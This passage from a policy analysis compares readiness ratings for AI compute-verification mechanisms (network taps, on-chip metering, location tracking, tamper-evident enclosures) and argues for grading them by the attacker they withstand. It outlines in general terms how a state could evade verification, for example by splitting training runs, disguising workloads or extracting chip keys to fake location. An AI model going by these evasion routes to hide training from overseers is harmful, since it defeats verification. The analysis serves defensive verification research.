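The attacks would be added to the ordinary tests, and the early ones would be fairly cheap. A few specialists could attack a tap on a bench before anyone had paid for a mock data centre, and if they succeeded, the designers could still change the circuit.

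The test's outcome depends on what counts as a success. The Deskbook tells the independent reviewers to set this standard before the test, without involving the people who play the adversary. In its example, the medical supply system might fail to notice a break-in and pass malicious software on to other systems. The reviewers could still count the test as a success if the system kept working and nobody had required it to detect intrusions.

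A tap could pass in the same way. If the tap is only required to hash correctly whatever passes through it, attackers who lay a second cable around it have not defeated it. The requirement would have to be that inspectors notice undeclared data leaving the building. Meeting that requirement depends on the taps, the building plans and the inspectors together, so a rating for the tap alone could not show that the verifier had met it.

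### Who plays the state

The Deskbook lets assessors choose the form of the attack. They can hire a red team, set up an opposing force, hold a table-top discussion of vulnerabilities or combine these. The choice depends on the technology, the cost and the need for secrecy. The programme office developing the system pays for the attack. Two taps could therefore both reach TRL 7, one after an afternoon's discussion and the other after a year of attacks by specialists.

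The budget matters because a failed attack is evidence only about attackers with similar means. Suppose a developer pays a red team $2 million and the team finds nothing. A state willing to spend $1 billion on defeating the tap could pay for 500 such efforts, or for one long effort with equipment the red team could not afford. Scher and Thiergart ask designers to assume a budget of that order. No developer is likely to match it, so assessors would have to use the smaller test to judge the larger threat. Under the Deskbook, they may extend test results using accepted analytical techniques. Engineers have such techniques for heat and vibration, but no comparable formula for estimating how many flaws another $998 million would uncover.

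A test can reproduce a prover's access more easily than its budget. The developer can give the red team the full design, many copies of the tap and control of a test building, which saves the team work that a real prover would have to do. Manufacturing is harder to include. If the prover's own companies will supply the taps, the red team should be able to make altered ones and try to get them past inspection, because a test that uses only finished taps from a trusted factory is less demanding.

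It is also unclear who has the necessary skills. Commercial laboratories can attack chips and casings, but they have little experience of acting as a government that controls its own suppliers. Intelligence agencies have that experience, but a realistic test could reveal their methods to the other side. Even the US military has gaps in its test capability. DOT&E, its operational test office, lists cyber among them and is working to modernise the stand-ins for enemy forces that it uses in tests.

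Under a mutual treaty, two rival states would have the same taps in their own data centres, so each could do part of the testing at home by ordering its own specialists to try to cheat. Neither would have to let the other's attackers in. But a state that found a working attack might keep it secret for its own use. A joint team would reduce this temptation, although its members might hold back their best methods.

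The test would also have to be repeated. According to the 2023 Guidebook, readiness assessments have no standard lifetime, but experts generally consider them valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. A ten-year treaty would therefore need 20 to 120 assessments. Negotiators would probably settle for fewer full attack tests, with extra ones after a design change or a newly published attack.

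### What TRL 9 means if nobody is caught

Years of treaty service without a detected violation would be poor evidence for TRL 9, but a defender of the standard scale can reasonably answer that realistic trials can count too. The US military does not wait for a war before it gives a weapon TRL 9, because its definition accepts mission conditions "such as those encountered in operational test and evaluation". For a tap, the equivalent would be staged cheating during normal service.

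Inspectors can estimate their detection rate from staged violations, but not from a record in which nothing happened. If they catch all of *n* independent staged violations, they can say with 95% confidence that they would catch at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of similar ones. Catching ten out of ten supports a detection rate of at least about 74%, and 29 out of 29 supports at least 90%. That many trials is practical, whereas measuring rare accidental faults takes millions. Fewer are needed here because a verifier can deter a cautious cheat without catching every violation.

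The state's attacks may not be similar to those in the trials, which measure detection only of attacks that the red team knows. Suppose the probability that the state has a secret attack that always escapes detection is *q*, and inspectors catch a share *t* of everything else. The chance of catching the state is then (1 − *q*) × *t*, which is 63% if *q* is 30% and *t* is 90%. Even if more trials showed that *t* was close to 100%, the chance could not exceed 70%. The trials cannot measure *q*, so experts would have to estimate it from the quality of the red team and the simplicity of the device.

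Staged cheating also needs safeguards, because a prover caught in a real violation could claim that it was a drill. The organisers would have to in advance either give a sealed list of the drills to someone both sides trust or publish the list's hash, so that nobody could add to the list afterwards.

With these changes, the standard scale can accommodate attackers, and a verifier would learn far more from the result than from an ordinary rating. Most of the information would be in the description of the test. A negotiator would learn little from "TRL 7" without knowing the red team's size, budget, time and access to the design and the factory. All of these could differ between tests of two devices rated at the same level, and a device that survived a stronger attack at TRL 6 might be a better choice than one that survived a weak attack at TRL 7.

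## Assessments that rate readiness and threats separately

A readiness grade could instead describe only how far development has progressed, with attackers discussed separately. Four reviews of AI verification published since 2024 take roughly this approach, using three or four broad grades in place of nine levels. The approach works only if the grades don't depend on assumptions about the attacker, but in these reviews they often do, and the assumptions aren't always disclosed.

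### Twenty mechanisms in four tiers

Ansari's assessment is the most detailed of the four and covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about their use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari found them by reviewing research from 2022 to 2026 on governing AI chips, together with engineering work on hardware security, and merged proposals that overlapped. Ansari then assigned each mechanism to one or more of four tiers.

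| Tier | TRL | What Ansari requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies' billing records |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering work remains, but no fundamental research | Locating chips by software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | The idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches built into chips |
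| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear path to building it | Chips that start a large training run only when several governments sign |

Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented state of the mechanism, and where sources disagree, Ansari takes the more cautious view. Ansari's method doesn't require assessors to look for the best published attack on the mechanism as well, though they could. Ansari acknowledges that chip companies and intelligence agencies may be ahead of the open literature on some mechanisms, but they may equally be ahead on ways to defeat them.

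The rule about disagreement leaves room for judgement. Ansari quotes a 2024 paper by Sastry and others that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", yet Ansari rates remote attestation, in which a chip sends signed reports about itself, one or two tiers higher. Ansari rates identity checks on cloud customers "near-term" but later lists them among the mechanisms deployable now. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, without a survey of experts or an independent review.

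The tiers also fit the standard scale only loosely. A working prototype is enough for Ansari's top tier, whereas Mankins requires a TRL 7 prototype to be at or near full scale and run in the real setting. Kimpson's current probe, which detected training on a single AI chip, is a working prototype, but that test would put it at perhaps TRL 4 or 5 on NASA's scale. Ansari puts untested concepts at TRL 1, although under NASA's definitions a formulated concept is already at TRL 2.

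Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This finding comes from a second set of scores, for how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty or self-regulation by industry. Six mechanisms are central to the treaty case, and four of them "require R&D": on-chip metering, the tamper-proof FlexHEG device, off-switches and proof of training. In a proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns, and the verifier re-runs short stretches of the training to check that each snapshot leads to the next.

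The other two core mechanisms are exceptions. Ansari considers inspections deployable now, and states already restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. A treaty signed soon could therefore rely on inspectors and supply controls, but not on chips that report their own use.

Ansari also compares the ratings with a deadline. Governments can require new features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to fade between 2032 and 2036. By the estimate given above, on-chip metering work begun in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. If the leverage fades in 2032, most of that range would be too late.

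### When one mechanism gets two ratings

Ansari's text gives nine of the 20 mechanisms two ratings, for various reasons. A power meter can already show that a building uses as much electricity as a large data centre, but distinguishing AI training from a climate simulation needs more work. Remotely disabling chips is rated "requires R&D" for its engineering and "speculative" for its politics, because many states would refuse to let others switch off their computers. The two ratings differ because of an attacker in only three cases: workload classification, remote attestation and, in part, location tracking.

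Ansari rates the training-detection software described earlier, known as workload classification, as "currently deployable" in cooperative settings and "near-term" where users try to evade it. Even its 95% accuracy with cooperative operators would be a problem under a treaty. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, it would raise 500 false alarms a month at a site that ran 10,000 of them.

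The second rating is harder to justify. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as the everyday use of a finished model by accepting a slowdown of, say, 20%, which it could easily tolerate. Ansari describes two other methods. A developer could split a training run as large as the one for BLOOM, an earlier language model, into 58 separate runs. It could also train a model across computers that rarely exchange results. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged results once every 38 minutes, so they produced much less of the constant traffic that marks ordinary training.

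Nobody has systematically tested the software against such evasion, so an evasion-resistant classifier cannot meet TRL 4, which requires a successful laboratory demonstration. By the standard definitions, it would be at TRL 2 or 3. Here "near-term" reflects Ansari's forecast that engineers could build such a classifier without fundamental research.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way around the problem that relies more on access than on better software. Inspectors would read the code of a permitted job while recording the chips' power use and network traffic. Later they would watch only the measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as high, within two years. A treaty that let inspectors see the code could therefore work with a weaker classifier than a treaty that didn't. Ansari's two ratings don't capture this difference.

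Remote attestation's rating falls from "near-term" to "requires R&D" when it must resist a state with physical access. For workload classification, Ansari describes the attacker only as someone who disguises a job, and doesn't specify a budget or skill level. A negotiator who compared the two harder cases would conclude that robust classification is closer to use than robust attestation, but part of that gap may exist only because Ansari assumed a weaker opponent for classification.

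By the same logic, some mechanisms with a single rating should have two. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that record how many operations it performs. A regulator could read them in a cooperative data centre, and Ansari recommends this for domestic rules in the near term. But Nvidia intended the counters for debugging, and the chip's built-in software gives access to them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an adversary. On-chip metering gets only one rating, "requires R&D", which is reasonable for a treaty but too low for a regulator working with cooperative cloud companies.

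Physical inspection has the opposite problem. Ansari rates it "currently deployable" but reports that the strictest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels for audits is not yet feasible. That level includes destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring for active deception. Inspectors could already count chips, but they are much less ready to find chips that a state has altered.

For remote attestation, Ansari's split ratings are close to an adversary-aware scale, since the same technology gets a lower grade against a named and stronger attacker. The ratings for the 20 mechanisms as a whole do not form such a scale. That would require rating every mechanism against the same attackers, much as CNAS sorts the contexts in which chips are deployed by how hostile they are, and it would require evidence from attacks. Ansari splits only some ratings, where the literature discusses evasion, and grades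 the harder case by estimating how much work remains.

### Three adversaries and a tamper-evident standard

Ansari does define attackers systematically, but in a separate analysis of governance hardware built into chips. It has three adversary tiers.

The first tier is commercial companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack software, for example by altering a chip's firmware or rearranging jobs to evade a classifier. Chips that run only signed firmware can stop much of this, and some high-end AI chips already have that protection.

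The second tier is well-funded non-state groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. With equipment on general sale, they can work out a secret key from small changes in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that a licence check fails. Ansari doubts that the metering design with 40,000-transistor blocks has room for defences against such attacks, judging by the space similar defences take up in bank cards and payment terminals. A FlexHEG device can concentrate its defences in one enclosure, but one successful attack would then defeat them all.

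States with specialist laboratories form the third tier. They can cut and rejoin a chip's circuits with an ion beam, or strip off its packaging and probe it. Ansari worries more about a hidden function added to a whole production run.

Ansari does not require hardware to be tamper-proof against all three. Against companies and non-state groups, it is enough if cheating costs more than complying. Against a state, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The standard for states follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA's seals, which have unique identifiers and show signs of interference when inspectors examine them during visits.

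Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips and alters 1,000 of them by hand. If inspectors pick 300 at random and recognise every altered chip in the sample, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the state alters only ten, the chance falls to about 3%, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model. A state that needs thousands of altered chips is therefore likely to be caught, as long as inspectors can choose their sample freely.

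The argument is weaker for a hidden function in every chip. Any sample would contain it, but the inspectors would have to recognise it, perhaps by slicing a chip and comparing its layers with the published design. They would also need to be confident that the design itself had no hidden function. Some attacks also leave no mark. Someone who works out a key by measuring a chip's power use from outside may not damage the chip, and the evidence would then have to come from elsewhere, such as a camera in the room or a chip that appears in two places in the registry.

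Ansari never combines the three adversary tiers with the four readiness tiers. For example, Ansari rates the readiness of on-chip metering and describes elsewhere how a state might attack it, but doesn't give separate ratings for its use against a company and against a state.

### Grades of high, medium and low

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, use only three grades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. It lists 35 measures and records how ready each one is and how much each of five proposed plans would depend on it. The definitions of readiness are short:

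- High: there are "no technological hurdles" to putting the measure in place.
- Medium: real-world use would take significant effort.
- Low: not even a functional prototype exists, and important aspects are still undefined.

None of these definitions mentions an attacker. Under them, 15 measures are rated high, 12 medium and eight low. Periodic inspections of data centres and continuous monitoring by inspectors or cameras are both rated high. Using hardware features to track chips is rated low, as is using them to monitor or restrict what the chips do.

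Two of the grades are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Software that monitors AI jobs is graded low, although cloud companies have long used broadly similar programs. Barnett and colleagues remark that software may be easier to subvert than other methods, so concern about attackers may have lowered the grade. Monitoring at the level of the data centre is graded high, and it includes classifying jobs by external measurements. The possibility of evasion seems to have had no effect on that grade. Barnett and colleagues call all their grades preliminary best estimates.

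Scher and Thiergart had also used the ratings high, medium and low eight months earlier, but with different meanings. High means that "the world basically knows how to do this". Medium means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. Low covers both very difficult engineering and severe political obstacles. They also estimate how many years design and introduction would take. They assume throughout that governments respond to AI with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they describe this assumption as very optimistic.

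Scher and Thiergart also assume one attacker throughout, the well-funded state described earlier, but their individual ratings do not always reflect this. One proposal is to recognise large training runs by the number of chips they use. They rate it low, because a state that controls all the jobs in a data centre can break one large job into many small ones. Another is to update the software of existing chips so that the chips stop working when a licence expires. They rate it medium, at one to three years, although they consider it very unlikely to withstand a state without other measures. The assumed attacker apparently did not lower this second rating, perhaps because Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and tamper-evident seals to the licences.

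Wasil and colleagues separate readiness and threats most sharply. They sort ten verification methods by how much research each still needs, and list ways to evade them in separate tables. For data-centre inspections, the expertise exists but nobody has settled which standards to require, and a state might hide chips or falsify the logs. Location tracking needs new hardware, and a state might modify the chip or fake its position. Read together, the tables give a fair picture of each method. But the evasion tables do not show how hard each evasion would be. Wasil and colleagues leave that to future exercises in which one team proposes ways to cheat and another proposes ways to catch it.

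### Three mechanisms compared

The table compares the four assessments. Only Ansari rates metering by name, so the other entries for metering use the nearest equivalent in each source.

| Assessment | Inspection of data centres | Location tracking | On-chip metering or monitoring | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Expertise exists; standards still open | Hardware needs research | Hardware, firmware and drivers need research | A state that hides violations; tricks listed separately |
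| Scher and Thiergart | High, under 1 year, for counting chips | High, 2–4 years, for timed signals | Medium, 2–5 years, for a FlexHEG device | A leading state with physical access |
| Barnett and colleagues | High | Low | Low | None in the definitions |
| Ansari | Currently deployable | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | Varies by mechanism |

The four largely agree about inspection. Wasil and colleagues are slightly more cautious because they count missing standards as unfinished work, while the others ask only whether the technology exists. But the high grades are for simple tasks. Scher and Thiergart treat the search for tampered chips as a separate job, which they think would be easy if the chips were tamper-evident. They expect such chips to be ready in one to five years.

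Ratings of location tracking vary the most, from high to low, even though Scher co-wrote both papers. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. Scher and Thiergart rate a method high if engineers know how to build it, and Barnett and colleagues rate it low if nobody has a prototype, so the same method can correctly get both ratings. The papers also rate different devices. Scher and Thiergart rate a chip that answers timed signals from distant servers, possibly without new hardware, while Barnett and colleagues rate secure hardware features and give FlexHEG as their example. Ansari's two ratings reflect almost the same distinction.

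The attacker also matters when timed signals are used to locate a chip. A server with a known position sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after ten milliseconds, the device that signed it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

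A chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying its answers, but cannot make it seem nearer without help. But someone who extracts the chip's key can put it into another device near the server, and that device can answer while the real chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years seems to be mainly for solving this problem, because they consider the signalling straightforward and think that chips with better protection for the key would take at least two years. A reader who sees only "high" would miss this. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of their report, states that remote location needs better protection against tampering, since current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from taking the key.

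After these ratings were made, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Under Ansari's rule of rating the most advanced documented version, software location tracking would probably now count as "currently deployable". But it may be no more resistant to a state than before. A government hiding a training run has good reason to interfere with the tool, unlike a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

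Industry's public statements are also an unreliable guide to readiness. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association opposed a bill on tracking AI chips, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, that the company could do what the bill asks. Foster added that they never put this in writing. Companies tend to exaggerate a technology's readiness when they want research money, and may understate it when they face a new legal duty.

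According to all four assessments, no finished metering system exists. Scher and Thiergart's "medium" looks more optimistic than Barnett and colleagues' "low", but much of the gap again comes from their definitions. A device can lack a prototype and still be within reach of 200 experts and a determined government. The assumed attacker narrows the gap here, because Scher and Thiergart include the tamper-proof enclosure in their estimate. Ansari's single rating leaves out the counters that a cooperative operator could use today.

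The four assessments are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Barnett and Scher each worked on two of them, including one they both worked on. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' grades when rating inspection and metering, and also cites Wasil and colleagues on inspection. If the first judgements were mistaken, the later ones could easily have repeated the mistake.

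### The case for simple tiers

Policymakers can act on a simple grade without knowing whether metering is at TRL 2 or TRL 3. Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume mechanisms rated "requires R&D" or "speculative" already exist, because nobody could enforce such laws. Ansari recommends that governments fund the research instead and, in the meantime, start on measures such as common standards for chip registries.

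The evidence would not support nine levels anyway. None of the four papers says this directly, but their caveats imply it. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which they call quick and preliminary. Some of their time ranges are very wide, such as 2 to 15 years for blocking the mathematical operations used in training. Ansari's transistor counts and timelines are other people's estimates, which Ansari has not verified. Rating such a mechanism TRL 5 rather than TRL 4 would imply tests that nobody has carried out.

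Rating readiness and threats separately also lets an assessor update one without the other. Nvidia's announcement raises the readiness of location tracking but does not change the threat of key theft. A newly published attack would change the threat rating but not the readiness rating. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly uses separate columns, listing on-site inspection as established but invasive, and location by signal delay as novel but not invasive. A government can then see that choosing signal delay over inspection would mean accepting a less established method in exchange for more privacy.

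The drawback is that people repeat the grade and drop the conditions, even within Ansari's paper. The summary table lists workload classification under both "currently deployable" and "near-term" without explaining that the first applies only to cooperative users. A later diagram places it among the deployable mechanisms for domestic regulation, again without the condition. The omission matters to domestic regulators as well as treaty negotiators, because regulators have to deal with companies that evade rules.

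Broad tiers can also hide differences that matter to a funder. "Currently deployable" covers everything from a prototype on trial in one real data centre to a product that has been in service for years. For the defence programmes described earlier, the important boundary was between TRL 6 and TRL 7. Ansari's tiers happen to keep that boundary formally, but they blur it in practice because any functional prototype qualifies for the top tier.

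Evidence on resistance to attack is even thinner than evidence on readiness, which may itself be too thin to support nine levels. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) list active concealment among the subjects their comparison of treaty proposals under-investigates. Rating all 20 of Ansari's mechanisms against all three adversary tiers would take 60 judgements. Baker and colleagues, who look at six layers of verification together, would want the combinations judged too. Most of the 60 entries would currently have to be "untested". That would still be more useful to a negotiator than a blank, because it would show which attack tests to fund first.

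## Grading mechanisms by the attacker they can withstand

Making a rating's main condition part of the grade is one way to keep it from getting lost. An assessor would then report that a network tap withstood attack by a specialist laboratory that had the full design and spare copies, or that nobody had attacked it yet. Researchers working on chip security, the theft of AI models and company audits have already built much of what such a scale would need.

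### Three settings for the same chip

In January 2024, CNAS argued that the defences an on-chip mechanism needs depend on where the chip will be used, and it distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. CNAS uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to escape a regulation.

Covert and open adversaries may have the same money and skill, but a covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught, so a mark left by tampering can deter it. An open adversary no longer cares about exposure. In *Part II* of a three-part study of FlexHEG devices, Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore match covert adversaries with tamper-evident enclosures and open ones with enclosures that permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in.

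An enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering is harder to build than a tamper-evident one. Its sensors have to keep working when the power is cut, which usually means a battery, and it has to destroy the chip before the attacker can stop it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the circuits, or a film of reactive material that burns them. A tamper-evident enclosure can probably do without the battery and the self-destruct mechanism.

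Whether devices must withstand covert or open attack by a state depends on the treaty. If the devices only verify compliance, Petrie and Aarne treat the state as covert, because the verifier needs no device to detect an open breach. If the devices must also keep chips within the rules after a state leaves the treaty, they have to withstand open attack. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert state operation to involve perhaps hundreds of specialists. An open one could use thousands and apply any successful method to every chip in the country.

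CNAS proposed introducing the defences in stages. Updated firmware, a device's built-in low-level software, could soon give exported chips an early form of the expiring licences described earlier, which the chip's maker or a regulator would renew. The next stage is to make chips tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less. The stages seem to fit the three contexts in order, although a firmware licence would also add some protection where smuggling is likely.

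CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. That covers development but not the replacement of older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start.

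The contexts could also guide export decisions. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to grant export licences for different regions according to the chip's security features, while another agency pays outsiders to find flaws. A chip could then go to a friendly country first and to a rival only after its defences had survived more testing. This is close to grading by attacker, but the three contexts describe where a chip might go, not how any particular chip performed under attack.

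### Five levels against thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, ranks attackers in more detail. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions. The report defines each of five security levels by the strongest operation that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Operations the company should be able to stop | Independent layers of security required |
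|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

The top two levels differ partly in how much effort the attacker makes. A leading state might run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year and save its best methods for a few targets. An important AI treaty would surely be one of those targets, so a device that can withstand a state's routine hacking may still be too weak.

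To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts to rate how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a particular attack generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. For example, eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for every class below the two state-level ones, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

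The levels therefore rest mainly on expert opinion, and experts disagree most about state attackers, the ones that matter most for a treaty. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. But some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, including states, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

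A treaty could not simply adopt these levels, because they are designed for a data centre whose owner wants to keep attackers out. Under a treaty, the prover would control many of the required measures, such as guards, staff vetting, access logs and searches of the premises. RAND also assumes that state attackers are foreign, and warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect from its own country's intelligence services operating at home.

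Moving a grade from one setting to the other can mislead, as with the TEE. RAND requires confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to withstand most state operations, but there the TEE sits behind several other layers of security, in a guarded building whose owner is on the defender's side. SL4 describes that whole arrangement, so it does not show that a TEE in a prover's data centre can resist a state.

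The levels also do not measure maturity. SL5 describes a goal, which RAND could define before anyone had built the equipment needed to meet it. The method can still be applied to other assets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the know-how behind AI models, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. The paper lists 44 ways of stealing that know-how and again matches five levels to five classes of attacker. Treaty hardware would need its own list, covering ways to produce false reports rather than ways to steal.

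### When the audited party may be lying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possibility, which RAND sets aside, that the party being examined is the deceiver. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies, graded by how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At higher levels, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. At the top level, they should be able to rule out deception large enough to matter.

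Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A verifier faces much the same problem as these auditors, but the levels would not show whether a device is ready. An audit that combines interviews, records and technical tests can reach a high level even if one of its instruments is weak, and an excellent device can be used in a poor audit. The audited party is also a company, which can hide documents but normally cannot order its chip suppliers, its power company and the police to support its story. RAND considers attackers as strong as a treaty requires, but they are outsiders, while Brundage and colleagues consider deception by the audited party itself but assume it has only a company's powers.

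### Scoring an attack by the effort it takes

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, provide a way to score attacks themselves. Laboratories try to break a product and estimate how much an attacker would need for each attack that works. The standard calls this the attack potential. Version 3.1 of its evaluation manual awards points for five factors:

- Time, from 0 for up to a day to 19 for more than six months.
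- Expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert.
- Knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for critical details that very few people hold.
- Access, from 0 for unlimited opportunity to 10 where opportunities are rare.
- Equipment, from 0 for ordinary tools to 9 for several different custom-built ones.

The laboratory adds up the points for each attack. An attack that scores under 10 requires only basic potential, one that scores 14 to 19 requires moderate potential, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. To pass at the top level, a product must have no known weakness that an attack scoring under 25 could exploit.

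The factors show how an attack becomes easier when the attacker is a prover. Suppose extracting a chip's secret key requires a month of expert work, a custom-built machine and critical details of the design. The table gives hypothetical scores for an outside thief and for a state whose companies designed the chip and keep it in their own building.

| Factor | Outside thief | Prover that designed and holds the chip |
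|---|---|---|
| Time: up to one month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: critical design details | 11 | 0 |
| Access: moderately difficult for the thief | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment: custom-built | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 17 |

The same attack's rating drops from "beyond high" to "moderate" because the prover already has the knowledge and the access. A certificate that was correct for a bank card could therefore mislead a verifier, even before anyone discovers a new attack. The open designs that FlexHEG's supporters want would remove the knowledge points for every attacker, so the device's score would have to come from other factors.

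The points also stop rising well short of a state's full effort. Seven months of work scores the same 19 as seven years, and a team of specialists scores 8 whether it has five members or five thousand. A laboratory can use the method to show that an attack needs more than a small group of experts, but the method would need higher categories to separate a wealthy company from a government that spends billions of dollars.

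Even so, a Common Criteria score is based on an attempt to break a particular product, unlike the RAND levels and the CNAS contexts. The score is a rating of the attack, so a verifier can recalculate it for a different attacker without repeating the test.

### Maturity and attack resistance on two axes

No published readiness scale for AI compute verification appears to grade mechanisms by attacker. Scher and Thiergart include sorting mechanisms by the adversaries they can resist in their list of future work, and they credit CNAS with having done this for some on-chip mechanisms. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on rating the readiness of AI systems, reviews scales that other researchers have adapted from the TRL, including one with nine levels for clinical AI and one with eleven that requires data audits before technical work begins. Those scales add data, governance, human factors and intended use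 to the TRL, but not an attacker.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* comes close to combining the two kinds of grade. In it, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND levels, asks US agencies to fund hardware security research in pursuit of SL5 and to bring the results to at least TRL 5. The proposal thus specifies both a maturity level and an attacker, although the asset to be protected is again an American AI system threatened from outside.

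A treaty scale could list each mechanism's ordinary TRL, which an assessor would assign without considering attacks, beside the strongest attacker the mechanism has withstood in a test. A third column could give the weakest attacker known or expected to defeat it. The table illustrates the idea and is not an established scale. Its placements are rough judgements from the published evidence.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Strongest attacker withstood | Weakest attacker known or expected to defeat it |
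|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial TEE | TRL 9 | Hostile software on the host machine | A skilled person with physical access, as in the 2025 attacks |
| Network tap for treaty use | TRL 2–3 | Untested | Unknown |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for an AI chip | TRL 2–3 | Untested on AI chips | A state with specialist laboratories, by expert judgement |

The TEE keeps its TRL 9, and the columns beside it keep that number from misleading readers. Its second entry is generous because it assumes that the products do what their makers designed them to do. More years in commercial clouds would not improve the third. A funder who wanted to move the TEE towards treaty use would have to pay for better physical defences and ways to check the silicon. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem.

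There is little evidence for the network tap on either axis. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle assemble from parts already on sale, but it invites readers to attack the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The parts are far more mature than TRL 3, but nobody has yet shown that they work together for this purpose.

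A test site for such equipment is now under development. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a cluster of sixteen AI chips in two servers, meant to test publicly which verification claims hold up against a competent adversary. The company states that this is not treaty-grade, and that the hardest parts of scaling to a hundred thousand chips are the number of devices and making sure they are correctly installed. Results from the site could replace "untested" in the tap's row, but only for the kinds of attackers the company can recruit.

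The uncertainty about the enclosure comes from adapting an old technology to a new product. IBM and Private Machines sell protective enclosures for small cryptographic processors that hold the highest rating under a US government standard. According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM one. An AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting in a probe. The existing products also respond to tampering, which is harder than recording it.

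Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This is an informed judgement rather than a test result, so it belongs in the last column, labelled as a judgement. A successful public attack would be firmer evidence.

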